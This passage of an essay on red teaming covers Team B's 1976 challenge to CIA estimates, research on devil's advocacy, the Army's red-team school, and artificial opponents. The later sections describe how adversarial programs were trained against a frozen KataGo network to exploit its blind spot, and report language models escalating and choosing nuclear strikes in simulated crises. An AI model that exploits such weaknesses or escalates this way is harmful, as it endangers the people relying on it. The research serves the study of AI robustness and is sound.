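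The suspicion about budgets is fair, but it cannot settle whether Red's victory was sound, because someone who wants money for missile defence may also be right that bases lack it. CNAS's *Confronting Chaos* (2021), the summary of Dougherty's article, says some defence thinkers called the 2020 defeat no big deal. Dougherty agrees that American teams lose war games all the time. For example, The War Zone's *Joint Chiefs Seek a New Warfighting Paradigm After Devastating Losses* reports that Lieutenant General Clint Hinote, then the Air Force's chief strategist, saw no point in playing a Chinese attack on Taiwan again because everyone knew that the United States would "lose fast". But Dougherty thinks the 2020 defeat mattered because it was caused by an assumption about information that should not have been in the draft.

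Dougherty's argument is stronger, because a single game is poor evidence about who would win a war. If Blue would win seven plays out of ten, it would still have a 30% chance of losing any one game. Hinote's confidence rests on repeated games, which are better evidence, but if every game uses the same assumptions about missiles and warning time, repetition won't correct any error in those assumptions. A single defeat is much better evidence against a claim that a plan is safe. The draft concept assumed Blue would have access to information, and one believable way of losing that access is enough to show that planners need an alternative.

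How believable the 2020 result is depends on details that are still classified. The Joint Staff could test it without revealing them by replaying the October game with the networks damaged to different degrees. If Blue loses only when the networks fail completely in the first hour, the finding is narrow and depends on how likely such a failure is. If Blue also loses with half of them working, concentrating the fleet was probably a mistake regardless of what Red can do to satellites. Estonian umpires could similarly vary the share of drones that get through. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, notes in *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023) that the Pentagon uses war games alongside exercises and modelling. Exercises and modelling are better suited than another war game to measuring how often a drone hits a moving vehicle or how long a jammed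 network stays down.

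## Red-team independence: Team B and the US Army's red-team school

Red's victory in the 2020 war game received attention partly because senior officers had their own reasons to welcome it. A red team with unwelcome findings needs stronger protection, usually called independence. An essay on The Forge (2023), an Australian military website, gives NATO's definition of independence as freedom from control or influence by others in matters of thinking and belief. An outsider can't inspect a team's beliefs but can ask four practical questions about its position.

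- Who picks the members? A sponsor who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing people who already hold it.
- Who may overrule their methods? In Millennium Challenge 2002, the controllers took Red's forces away from Van Riper while he was still Red's commander.
- Who hears the findings? A team may report only to the staff whose plan it criticises, or it may have a way past them, as the Pentagon's chief weapons tester does by reporting to Congress.
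- Who must answer them? A commander can listen politely to a red team and then do nothing.

A team can be free in some of these respects but not others, and a team that is free in most of them can still be wrong.

### How Team B came about

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House, believed that the CIA was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. It objected to the annual national estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental war. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the board asked President Ford in August 1975 to authorise a rival analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, suggested that it first examine an estimate then in progress. The board did so, found weaknesses, and asked again in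 April 1976. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed.

The board and the CIA set up three panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually means the panel on objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included a retired general, Daniel Graham, and two officials who had worked on arms control, Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz.

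The board helped choose the members. Team B's report, which the CIA released in 2006 as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that they were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Pipes also did some recruiting. The CIA's record of the 18 August meeting, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), notes that he hoped to bring in Nitze.

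In the other three respects, Team B had about as much freedom as a red team can get. It saw the CIA's secret data. Under the agreed rules, it was supposed to produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its 12 weeks criticising earlier estimates, and nobody stopped it. The CIA's *Recommendations of Team "B"* shows that it addressed its proposals for reform to the board's chairman, through Bush. The CIA's analysts also had to answer the three panels at three formal meetings.

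### The charge against the estimates

Team B called mirror-imaging perhaps the gravest single cause of the estimates' errors. Its argument went like this:

1. Satellites and intercepted signals show which weapons the Soviet Union has, but not what it wants them for.
2. Analysts can't interpret the weapons without some view of their purpose.
3. If they do not work out that purpose from Soviet history, writings and politics, they will supply one from their own society.
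4. Americans regard war as abnormal, nuclear war as mutual suicide and military spending as money lost to living standards.
5. The estimates therefore portrayed a Soviet leadership that wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and would then prefer to spend its money on something else.

Some past estimates supported Team B's case. In the 1964 national estimate, US analysts found no reason to believe that Moscow wanted to match the number of American intercontinental missiles. By 1970 the Soviet Union had at least 1,254 such missiles, according to Soviet archive figures in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008). The United States had 1,054.

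The intelligence agencies' own staff checked the charge in the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft assessment based on estimates going back to 1960, and largely upheld it. According to the draft, the Soviet military had toyed under Khrushchev with assured destruction, the doctrine that each side is safe because either could destroy the other after being attacked. The Soviets had dropped the idea by the mid-1960s, and American analysts could have learned this from material they already had.

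The reviewers disputed some of the examples. On submarine detection and directed-energy weapons, they found that the estimators had discussed how Soviet and American approaches differed and had reached their conclusions by analysis. They also traced the low missile forecasts of the late 1960s to ordinary errors, such as expecting deployments to stop because the missiles were becoming obsolete. They judged Team B's own picture of Soviet aims to be "asserted, not documented".

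### What later evidence did to Team B's claims

Missile accuracy is the clearest test because Soviet test data later became available. Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. A smaller circle means a better chance of destroying an American missile in its concrete silo. One of the technical panels argued that the CIA was underrating Soviet accuracy, and the estimates issued after 1976 moved closer to the panel's view.

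| Soviet missiles | Consensus in 1974 | Estimates after Team B | Soviet figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First with several independently aimed warheads, deployed from 1974 | About 470 m | About 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 280 m, expected in the early 1980s | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The CIA had already overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the panel overestimated it by more. For warheads of the same yield, effectiveness against a hardened silo varies roughly with the inverse square of the error. A missile accurate to 400 metres is therefore about three times as effective as one accurate to 700 metres ((700 ÷ 400)² ≈ 3.1).

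Podvig blames the panel for only part of the mistake. The change from 470 to 400 metres mattered little by itself, and the agencies then seem to have mistaken the improved missiles of 1977 for a more advanced generation. Together, these errors raised alarm that American missiles were open to a surprise attack, and this "window of vulnerability" influenced American weapons programmes for years. By his reconstruction, American intelligence credited the Soviet force with an ability to destroy silos that it barely reached a decade later, in 1991.

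Team B also expected the Soviet Union to have produced perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. In a 1993 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Anne Cahn, a former arms-control official and a severe critic of the panel, put the actual number at 235.

According to the estimates, Soviet forces had little prospect of finding American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B replied that, given the money the Soviets were spending, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and that they might already have secretly deployed one that did not rely on sound. This reasoning was worse than a bad forecast, because if failing to find a system counts as a sign that it may exist, no search can show that the claim is wrong. Team B also objected, reasonably, that the odds were not zero, but no such system has come to light.

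The dispute over Soviet intentions is harder to settle. Senior Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War said that they had not sought the ability to strike first and win. Their word alone would not be enough, but Podvig finds support for it in the archives. After a long quarrel around 1970, Soviet leaders chose to put their new missiles in hardened silos, where they could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, rather than keep vulnerable missiles that were useful only if fired first. Hardened silos would also help a country that hoped to fight a long nuclear war, so the decision does not rule out Team B's view.

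Team B was right that Soviet generals did not think like American theorists of deterrence. Warsaw Pact documents opened after 1989 show that they planned to fight a war in Europe by attacking, with nuclear weapons if necessary. But a plan for fighting a war isn't evidence of a wish to start one, and Team B moved too easily from one to the other. It argued that Communist rulers had to tell their own people roughly what they meant, because officials would take their words as orders. This was a reason to read Soviet doctrine closely, but it also made doctrine a guide to character, the mistake that Kent, who had briefed Team B, had ridiculed in the mock Kremlin staff.

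The panel could therefore recognise the CIA's mirror-imaging without being a reliable judge of the Soviet Union. Outsiders who don't share an organisation's assumptions may notice them quickly, but they also need evidence for their own assumptions.

### In defence of a one-sided panel

The Senate committee accepted that outsiders should review the estimates, but it objected to the choice of people, which it thought had made the outcome of the panel on objectives "predetermined". Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort". He pointed out that the agencies could already record dissent, and that the Department of Defense had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA or the State Department.

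Pulcini notes in *Breaking the ONE* that most scholars have also interpreted the episode in light of the panel's hard-line membership. But Team B still has defenders. In *Team B*, a 1986 essay for *Commentary* magazine, Pipes defended the panel's record against what he considered a myth, and in 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted extracts from the report in *From the Archives*.

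Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan made a good case for the selection. The board wanted to know why past estimates had gone wrong in one direction, so it asked people who disagreed with them. He compared this with an imaginary 1962 panel of analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. That panel would have been just as one-sided, but useful. He proposed judging rival analyses by how well they predicted and explained events. That test seemed to favour Team B in 1978, but not when applied to the Backfire bomber and missile accuracy a few years later.

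Senator Malcolm Wallop added that the committee could not judge the quality of two analyses while refusing to ask which was correct. The technical panels show why he was right. The committee praised their "mutual give-and-take" with the CIA and called their results the most rewarding, yet one panel persuaded the agencies to adopt a less accurate figure. Courtesy and a fair procedure did not help, because both sides had overestimated Soviet missiles and neither had seen the Soviet test results.

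Wallop wanted separate teams, each making the best case it could. This resembles a court, where a lawyer may be one-sided because an equally capable opponent argues the other side before a judge. Team B's opponents were not equally capable advocates, as the committee found that the CIA had sent relatively junior specialists to debate famous men. The board also commissioned no panel that thought the estimates too alarming. Details leaked to the press, and in late December 1976 they appeared in the *New York Times* in what the committee called garbled and one-sided form. A press article claimed that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees", which the committee said was untrue.

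### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Instead of recruiting real opponents, an organisation can tell one of its own people to argue against a plan. This role is called devil's advocate, after the Catholic Church official who argued against making a candidate a saint. It can provide dissent without bringing in a faction, but laboratory experiments suggest that it is a weaker substitute for real opponents than it appears.

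Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared sincere dissenters with assigned devil's advocates. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers had students consider a problem in small groups in which one person argued for a minority view. In some groups, that person appeared to believe the view. In others, the experimenters had openly assigned her to argue it. Some of these groups knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned view, some knew that she disagreed, and some did not know what she thought. The apparently sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. In a companion study the same year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for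 what they already believed.

Assigned dissent still seems to be better than none, though worse than genuine dissent. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than simply accepting an expert's recommendation.

Students are a poor model of a military staff. They are mostly strangers who meet briefly, and nobody's career depends on the answer. A major who believes the general's plan will fail takes a risk by saying so. The risk is smaller if questioning the plan is officially the major's job, but the experiments can't measure this advantage because students have little to lose by disagreeing. Staff officers also know far more about the subject than students know about a problem they have just read, so they may judge an objection on its merits and care less whether the speaker believes it.

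For *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey studied people more like a military staff. They formed 67 groups of three from 201 employees and managers of companies and public bodies. In some groups all three members had already preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed. In half the conditions, groups used a formal devil's advocate procedure. The groups then chose what further information to read. Real disagreement did more than the procedure to stop groups from asking mainly for information that supported their preference. The result suggests that the student findings extend to working adults, though these were still temporary groups without a chain of command.

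The research supports both sides of the Senate's argument about Team B. The CIA probably gained more from people who really disagreed with it than from colleagues told to pretend they did. But Team B's members had been chosen because they agreed with one another on the main question, and groups like that look for evidence that confirms their view. A sceptic on the panel might have asked what evidence would show that a hidden submarine detector did *not* exist.

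### A school for questioning plans

The Defense Science Board's 2003 study found that red teaming had a mixed record across the Pentagon. It warned that a red team can have too little independence, if the bureaucracy captures it, or too much, if it is so far from the decision that nobody takes notice. A team that deals too little with Blue may seem like another critic on the sidelines, and one that leaks its findings may lose the decision-makers' trust. Leaks damaged trust in Team B's exercise in much the same way, although nobody established who was responsible. The study therefore recommended that senior leaders protect red teams and take them seriously, and that Red and Blue work closely together.

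In 2004 the US Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to put red teamers inside its own headquarters. Gerber traces the school to errors in planning the Iraq war. American planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces, failed to see that purging members of Saddam Hussein's party could feed an insurgency, and underestimated sectarian violence. Graduates received an official code for trained red teamers, 7J, on their records and went to work on ordinary staffs.

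One technique the school taught, "four ways of seeing", asks how each side sees itself and how each sees the other. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026), in which an Army Reserve officer argues for more red teams, illustrates it with the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies invented an army under General Patton opposite Calais, and the Germans kept troops at Calais to meet it. The planners understood what German commanders expected of Patton, which differed from what the Allies intended. The example explains the technique well, but it isn't evidence about the school, which opened 60 years later.

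Within a decade of the school's founding, many combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as space, had adopted similar methods. Joint doctrine encouraged but did not require commanders to use red teams for independent review. According to Oren, the Army stopped funding the school in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million, about one per cent of what Millennium Challenge had cost, on other priorities. He cites a *Forbes* article from October 2020, so the figure comes from a report of the plan to close the school.

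The Army named no successor. In September 2024, nearly three years later, its records still listed 235 posts for certified red teamers. Oren also counts only 10 mentions of red teaming in the Army's main planning manual, which runs to more than 400 pages, compared with 61 in the Marine Corps equivalent. Counting mentions is a crude measure, since one sentence requiring commanders to hear the red team would matter more than 60 sentences of praise. Oren also reports that most red teamers now sit in intelligence sections, where they usually play the enemy. Gerber describes the same shift at the combatant commands, many of which kept a red cell to imitate the adversary but dropped the team that questioned the command's own reasoning.

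Neither of them shows that the trained teams improved results across the force. Oren relies on examples, such as a retired general's recollection that red-team analysis helped the 7th Infantry Division in the 1989 invasion of Panama, and on the belief that red teams might have prevented mistakes in Iraq. A fair test would compare plans that a red team had reviewed with similar plans that had not been reviewed. The Army had 17 years to make that comparison but has not published one, and a school without such evidence is easy to cut.

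### Acknowledged and left out

Central Command's Red Team belonged to the headquarters whose plans it examined. In 2013 the planners responded to its doubts about the Afghan forces and Assad's expected fall by acknowledging that things might turn out differently, but they left the alternatives out of the formal plans.

Gerber gives three reasons: planners had no clear way to write a contingency plan without an explicit order, they had no incentive to complicate work that was already complicated, and no rule required them to show the alternatives to the decision-makers. Nobody in her account silenced the team or changed its methods, so the failure concerned the last two of the four questions. The findings reached the planners, but nobody had to pass them on to the commander or respond to them.

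The planners had objections too, and she calls them legitimate.

- *Checking assumptions takes time that planners do not have.* She replies that a false assumption discovered during a war can cost months or years, so it is cheaper to find it in the briefing room. This is true of the assumptions that turn out to be false. A team that questions everything will also delay sound plans, and she offers no estimate of how often that happens.
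- *Constant challenge will damage cooperation.* Her answer is that the team tests the plan's logic and does not second-guess the commander. A planner whose work is on the table may not feel the difference, which is a reason to bring the team in early, before anyone has a finished plan to defend.
- *Red teams find problems and nothing changes.* She accepts this as a description but blames the system around the team. It is the most serious objection, because it was true of her own team.
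- *War games already test the plan.* She replies that they leave its premises alone. A war game about Afghanistan could have given the Afghan army its official strength and never asked whether the soldiers would fight.

The British *Red Teaming Handbook*, as described in The Forge, has a short procedure for such premises. Planners write a brief account of the situation and mark its stated assumptions, then its hidden ones, which words such as "typically" or "generally" often signal. For each hidden assumption, they ask whether it is still valid and how the plan would change if it were not. Central Command's planners admitted that an assumption might be false, but they had no order to work out how the plan would change.

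Gerber would supply that order, modeling it on a 2015 rule that requires analysts at American intelligence agencies to identify their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they rejected them. Planners would have to present a red team's findings to the commander and explain in writing any decision not to adopt them. They would also review core assumptions whenever they revised a plan, or sooner if forecasts showed a need, for example when a partner army's strength began to fall. Only commands that constantly plan for large wars would need a permanent red team. Oren, by contrast, wants trained red teamers down to the battalion, a unit of about 600 people.

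Busy staff could fill in the written answers without thinking, and Gerber herself cites a 2024 Data & Society study which found that organisations often adopt red teaming for appearances. The rule would work better if it covered only the few assumptions that would wreck the plan if they were false. In 2013, Central Command would have written a page explaining why it expected Afghan forces to hold, and a later commander could have checked that reasoning as foreign troops and money left the country. The rule would not have obliged the command to agree with its red team, and Team B is a good reason not to require agreement.

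## Artificial opponents: Go programs and language models

A human red team needs pay, posts and a senior officer willing to protect its members' careers. A computer program that plays the enemy is cheaper and doesn't need that protection. Researchers have built programs that play opponents in board games and air combat and, more recently, whole governments in simulated crises. But a program's model of the enemy depends on how it was trained. A program that learns by playing copies of itself has mirror-imaging built into its training, while one that learns from text picks up what people have written about foreign leaders, which may be quite different from how those leaders reason.

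### How a program learns from its own copies

The board game Go is useful for studying mirror-imaging in a machine because researchers can check any suspected weakness by playing more games. Two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo, released in 2019 by the programmer David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. It learns by self-play, in a loop:

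1. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using the probabilities to pick promising lines and the estimate to evaluate where they lead. Programmers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions examined.
3. After the game, the training procedure adjusts the network. Its move probabilities shift towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimate shifts towards the actual result.
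4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

In step 2, the program uses its own network to predict its opponent's reply. This is sensible in training, where the program plays against itself. It is also very close to Heuer's definition of mirror-imaging.

In theory, idealised self-play ends at a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like Go is a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Real programs can fall short because they cycle through strategies, as a rock-paper-scissors player would by always switching to whatever beats the last move. They can also share a blind spot with their opponent. Suppose the network wrongly rates a certain shape of stones as safe. The player who owns the shape doesn't defend it, and the other player doesn't attack it because the same network rates the attack as hopeless. The shape survives, and training reinforces the error. Similarly, two officers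 who both assume that nobody blows up bridges could repeat the river exercise many times without either of them attacking a bridge.

### An attacker that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such blind spots in KataGo's strongest network of the time. They froze the network so that it could not learn from its defeats. Their attacking program could feed any position into the network and see the output, but it could not read the network's internal settings. During games, the program could make only legal moves.

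The attacker trained against the frozen KataGo instead of copies of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which removed the mirror-imaging. It started from random play, so Wang and colleagues first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo and raised the difficulty as it improved.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search by exploiting a technicality. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that computer programs use. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

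They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and this one exploited a weakness in KataGo's understanding of the game. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game KataGo's network typically put its own chance of winning above 99 per cent, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attacker also beat the unpatched KataGo:

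| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Extra search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence.

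The Go program KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversarial policy, an attacker trained to beat KataGo in particular. The attacker is poor at Go in general, and ordinary amateurs beat it. Anyone who ranked opponents by general strength would have dismissed it as harmless.

One objection is that a real enemy could not practise against a copy of Blue. Training the attacker also took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo had. Without further practice, the attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. But the team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap by hand. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones,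 a handicap that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. People could therefore exploit the weakness without a copy of KataGo, although the researchers had needed one to find it. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the trap before, although Go players had been practising with KataGo and studying its analysis for about three years.

### Patches and new attackers

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. By May 2023 the old attacker won fewer than one game in 50 against a patched network that used little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against patched networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, using a variation on the same trap.

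Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to end this cycle. They started with newer versions of KataGo, which had practised the trap positions at least twice as much as earlier ones. An attacker trained with 6 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits. It used an entirely different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating a position blocked the recapture. Another attacker, using a larger version of the ring, beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

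Tseng and colleagues then ran a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42 per cent of its games against the last one at 65,536 visits. They also trained a separate attacker without playing it against the intermediate versions, using less than 5 per cent of KataGo's training computation. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The arms race had therefore made KataGo much harder for a new attacker to beat, provided KataGo had time to search.

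Another possible cause was the network's design. KataGo and the other programs known to fall for the trap probably all used convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu suspected that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, and that this rule failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but an attacker using the ring beat it 78 per cent of the time.

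With the network design largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and reasoning has little reason to explore. They inferred this by elimination and did not train an equally strong program without self-play to see whether it avoided the trap. They also allow that deep learning more generally may be at fault.

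Training a good new Red took most of the computation. Defending KataGo against any fixed attack took little, but in the arms race the attacker's training took 18 times as much computation as KataGo's. Human novices, by contrast, can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation.

More recent work has looked for attackers that need fewer resources and for better forms of self-play. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a program plays badly. It needs no specially trained attacker and can be used on programs of any design. In *GARIP* (2026), researchers tested self-play programs in six small games by freezing each program and training a fresh opponent to beat it. In Connect Four and Othello, programs were harder to exploit if their training also pulled them towards a running average of their own past play. In Animal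 Shogi, a relative of Japanese chess played on a 3-by-4 board, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, and the fresh opponent won only 25 per cent of games.

Plain self-play therefore does not always produce an exploitable program. It failed in games where training kept cycling through the same strategies, which did not happen in Animal Shogi. The weakness involving ring-shaped groups in Go, though, looks more like a shared blind spot than a result of cycling, and an average of a program's past versions may well have the same blind spot.

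### A simulated dogfight and a real one

In August 2020 a program beat an experienced human pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Eight teams entered programs that flew a simulated F-16 fighter. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won all five rounds against an Air Force F-16 instructor with the call sign "Banger".

The rules favoured the program in several ways.

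- Both sides flew the same aircraft and had only guns, so there were no missiles, wingmen or ground defences to think about.
- The simulator told the program exactly where both aircraft were and how they were moving, while the pilot had to look for his opponent through a virtual-reality headset.
- A shot counted when the target was within range and inside a very narrow cone ahead of the nose, which rewarded the program's precise aim.
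- Nobody could die in a collision.

The most important tactic of Heron's program was to fly straight at the pilot and fire as the two aircraft closed, which it did repeatedly. American pilots don't train to fight like this because safety rules make them keep a minimum distance from each other, and Banger had spent his career practising against people who obeyed those rules. The program had learned in a simulator where there was no penalty for breaking them, so part of its advantage came from the artificial setting and part from the habits of Blue's training. A real enemy pilot wouldn't be bound by American training rules either, though he would presumably want to survive the pass.

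DARPA and the Air Force then moved the programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. Programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought mock battles over California against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA reported 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during that period. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to take over. DARPA did not publish a score. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and described its contest with an experienced pilot as roughly even.

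The flights removed some of the simulator's advantages, since the programs had to cope with real air and a real aircraft. The programs also had to follow human pilots' training rules, which limited the close head-on attack that had worked so well in 2020. This was the only responsible choice with people in both cockpits, but it means the flights are good evidence that a program can manoeuvre safely near a human pilot and much weaker evidence of how an enemy's program would fight. Tests of autonomous weapons have the same problem.

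### Language models in command

A language model learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing, and its makers usually train it further to follow instructions and avoid harm. It can therefore play an official in a war game without anyone programming it for that game. The idea of replacing players with computers is much older. In early American war games, computer models played more "rationally" than people and also used nuclear weapons more often.

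In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation was named after a colour and had a history and goals based loosely on those of a real country. On each turn a model chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. They ran each of five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the safety training) ten times in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident.

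The researchers scored each action by its severity, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear one. Even in the scenario without an incident, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. None of the five models showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days in any scenario, and all tended to build up armed forces. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, but GPT-4-Base did in about 7 per cent of its actions, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it."

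In each run, the same model played all eight nations, with a different briefing for each. If GPT-3.5 tends to answer an arms build-up with another, all eight governments will do it, and the result looks like an arms race between states. The design does not show what GPT-3.5 would do against a government that reasoned differently. Rivera and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have learned to escalate from the international relations literature, which pays more attention to how crises get worse than to how they end. They also describe the experiment as an illustration and note that different prompts might have changed the results.

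Rivera and colleagues had no human comparison, but Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) included one in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. In a two-move game, each team advised the US President during a crisis near Taiwan, in which Chinese militia boats surrounded an American carrier group. In the second move, an American autonomous weapon misfired and killed some of the militia, and the players had to plan for China's response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, 80 times for each set-up.

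Overall, the models' choices resembled those of the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the closest match on this measure but the most confrontational of the three in other respects. It fired at Chinese vessels more often when Lamparth and colleagues added the President's priorities (protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation) to its briefing.

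The models were much worse at playing different kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues told the models in some games that every team member was a strict pacifist, and in others that every member was an aggressive sociopath. No model's choices differed significantly between the two in either move. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with one another, even when told to argue, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". A Red staff like this would be useless for studying how a divided enemy government behaves.

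The experiment is also only indirect evidence about Red players, because the models played the American side. The game randomly assigned China a posture of seeking either escalation or the status quo. The experts' answers also reflected an American perspective, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that matched them perfectly would have played Blue well.

### Three models and a nuclear crisis

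In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from descriptions of 30 steps between surrender and all-out nuclear war.

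| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win columns leave out the games that models played against themselves. The percentages in the last column fit 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of the self-play game, so the gap between 86 and 64 per cent is only three appearances. The change in GPT-5.2 is more striking. It was restrained and lost every open-ended game against a rival, but won three-quarters of the games with a time limit, sometimes with a sudden nuclear attack near the end. Payne notes that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

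All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the two cases involving GPT-5.2, the game's random accidents turned a severe but lesser action into all-out war. Payne included these accidents to imitate miscommunication and technical failure, and the other side could not tell that they were accidents.

In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, so these players could not have reproduced Khrushchev's withdrawal from Cuba. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that the models' training may discourage capitulation, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

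Payne had no human players, so he could compare the models only with historical experience and theories of deterrence. He considers their use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards. It is, but human players in a game also know that nobody will die, so a fair comparison would need experts playing the same 21 games.

### Mirror-imaging by a model

In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 misread Claude much as Kent's analysts misread Khrushchev. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it often went further than it had said it would. GPT-5.2 wrote that this showed "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude could not foresee how others would read its choices or could not control its own escalation. Payne calls this assessment "pure projection", arguing that GPT-5.2 mistook a deliberate strategy for incompetence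 because it valued consistency itself.

Payne's interpretation is plausible but not certain. The evidence that Claude acted deliberately comes largely from the explanations the models had to write before choosing, and a written explanation does not always give the real reason for a choice. GPT-5.2's forecasts are better evidence, because Payne could check them against what happened. On average, they underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be, but in open-ended games they were more accurate than Gemini's. A model can therefore predict most of an opponent's moves and still be wrong about the reason for them.

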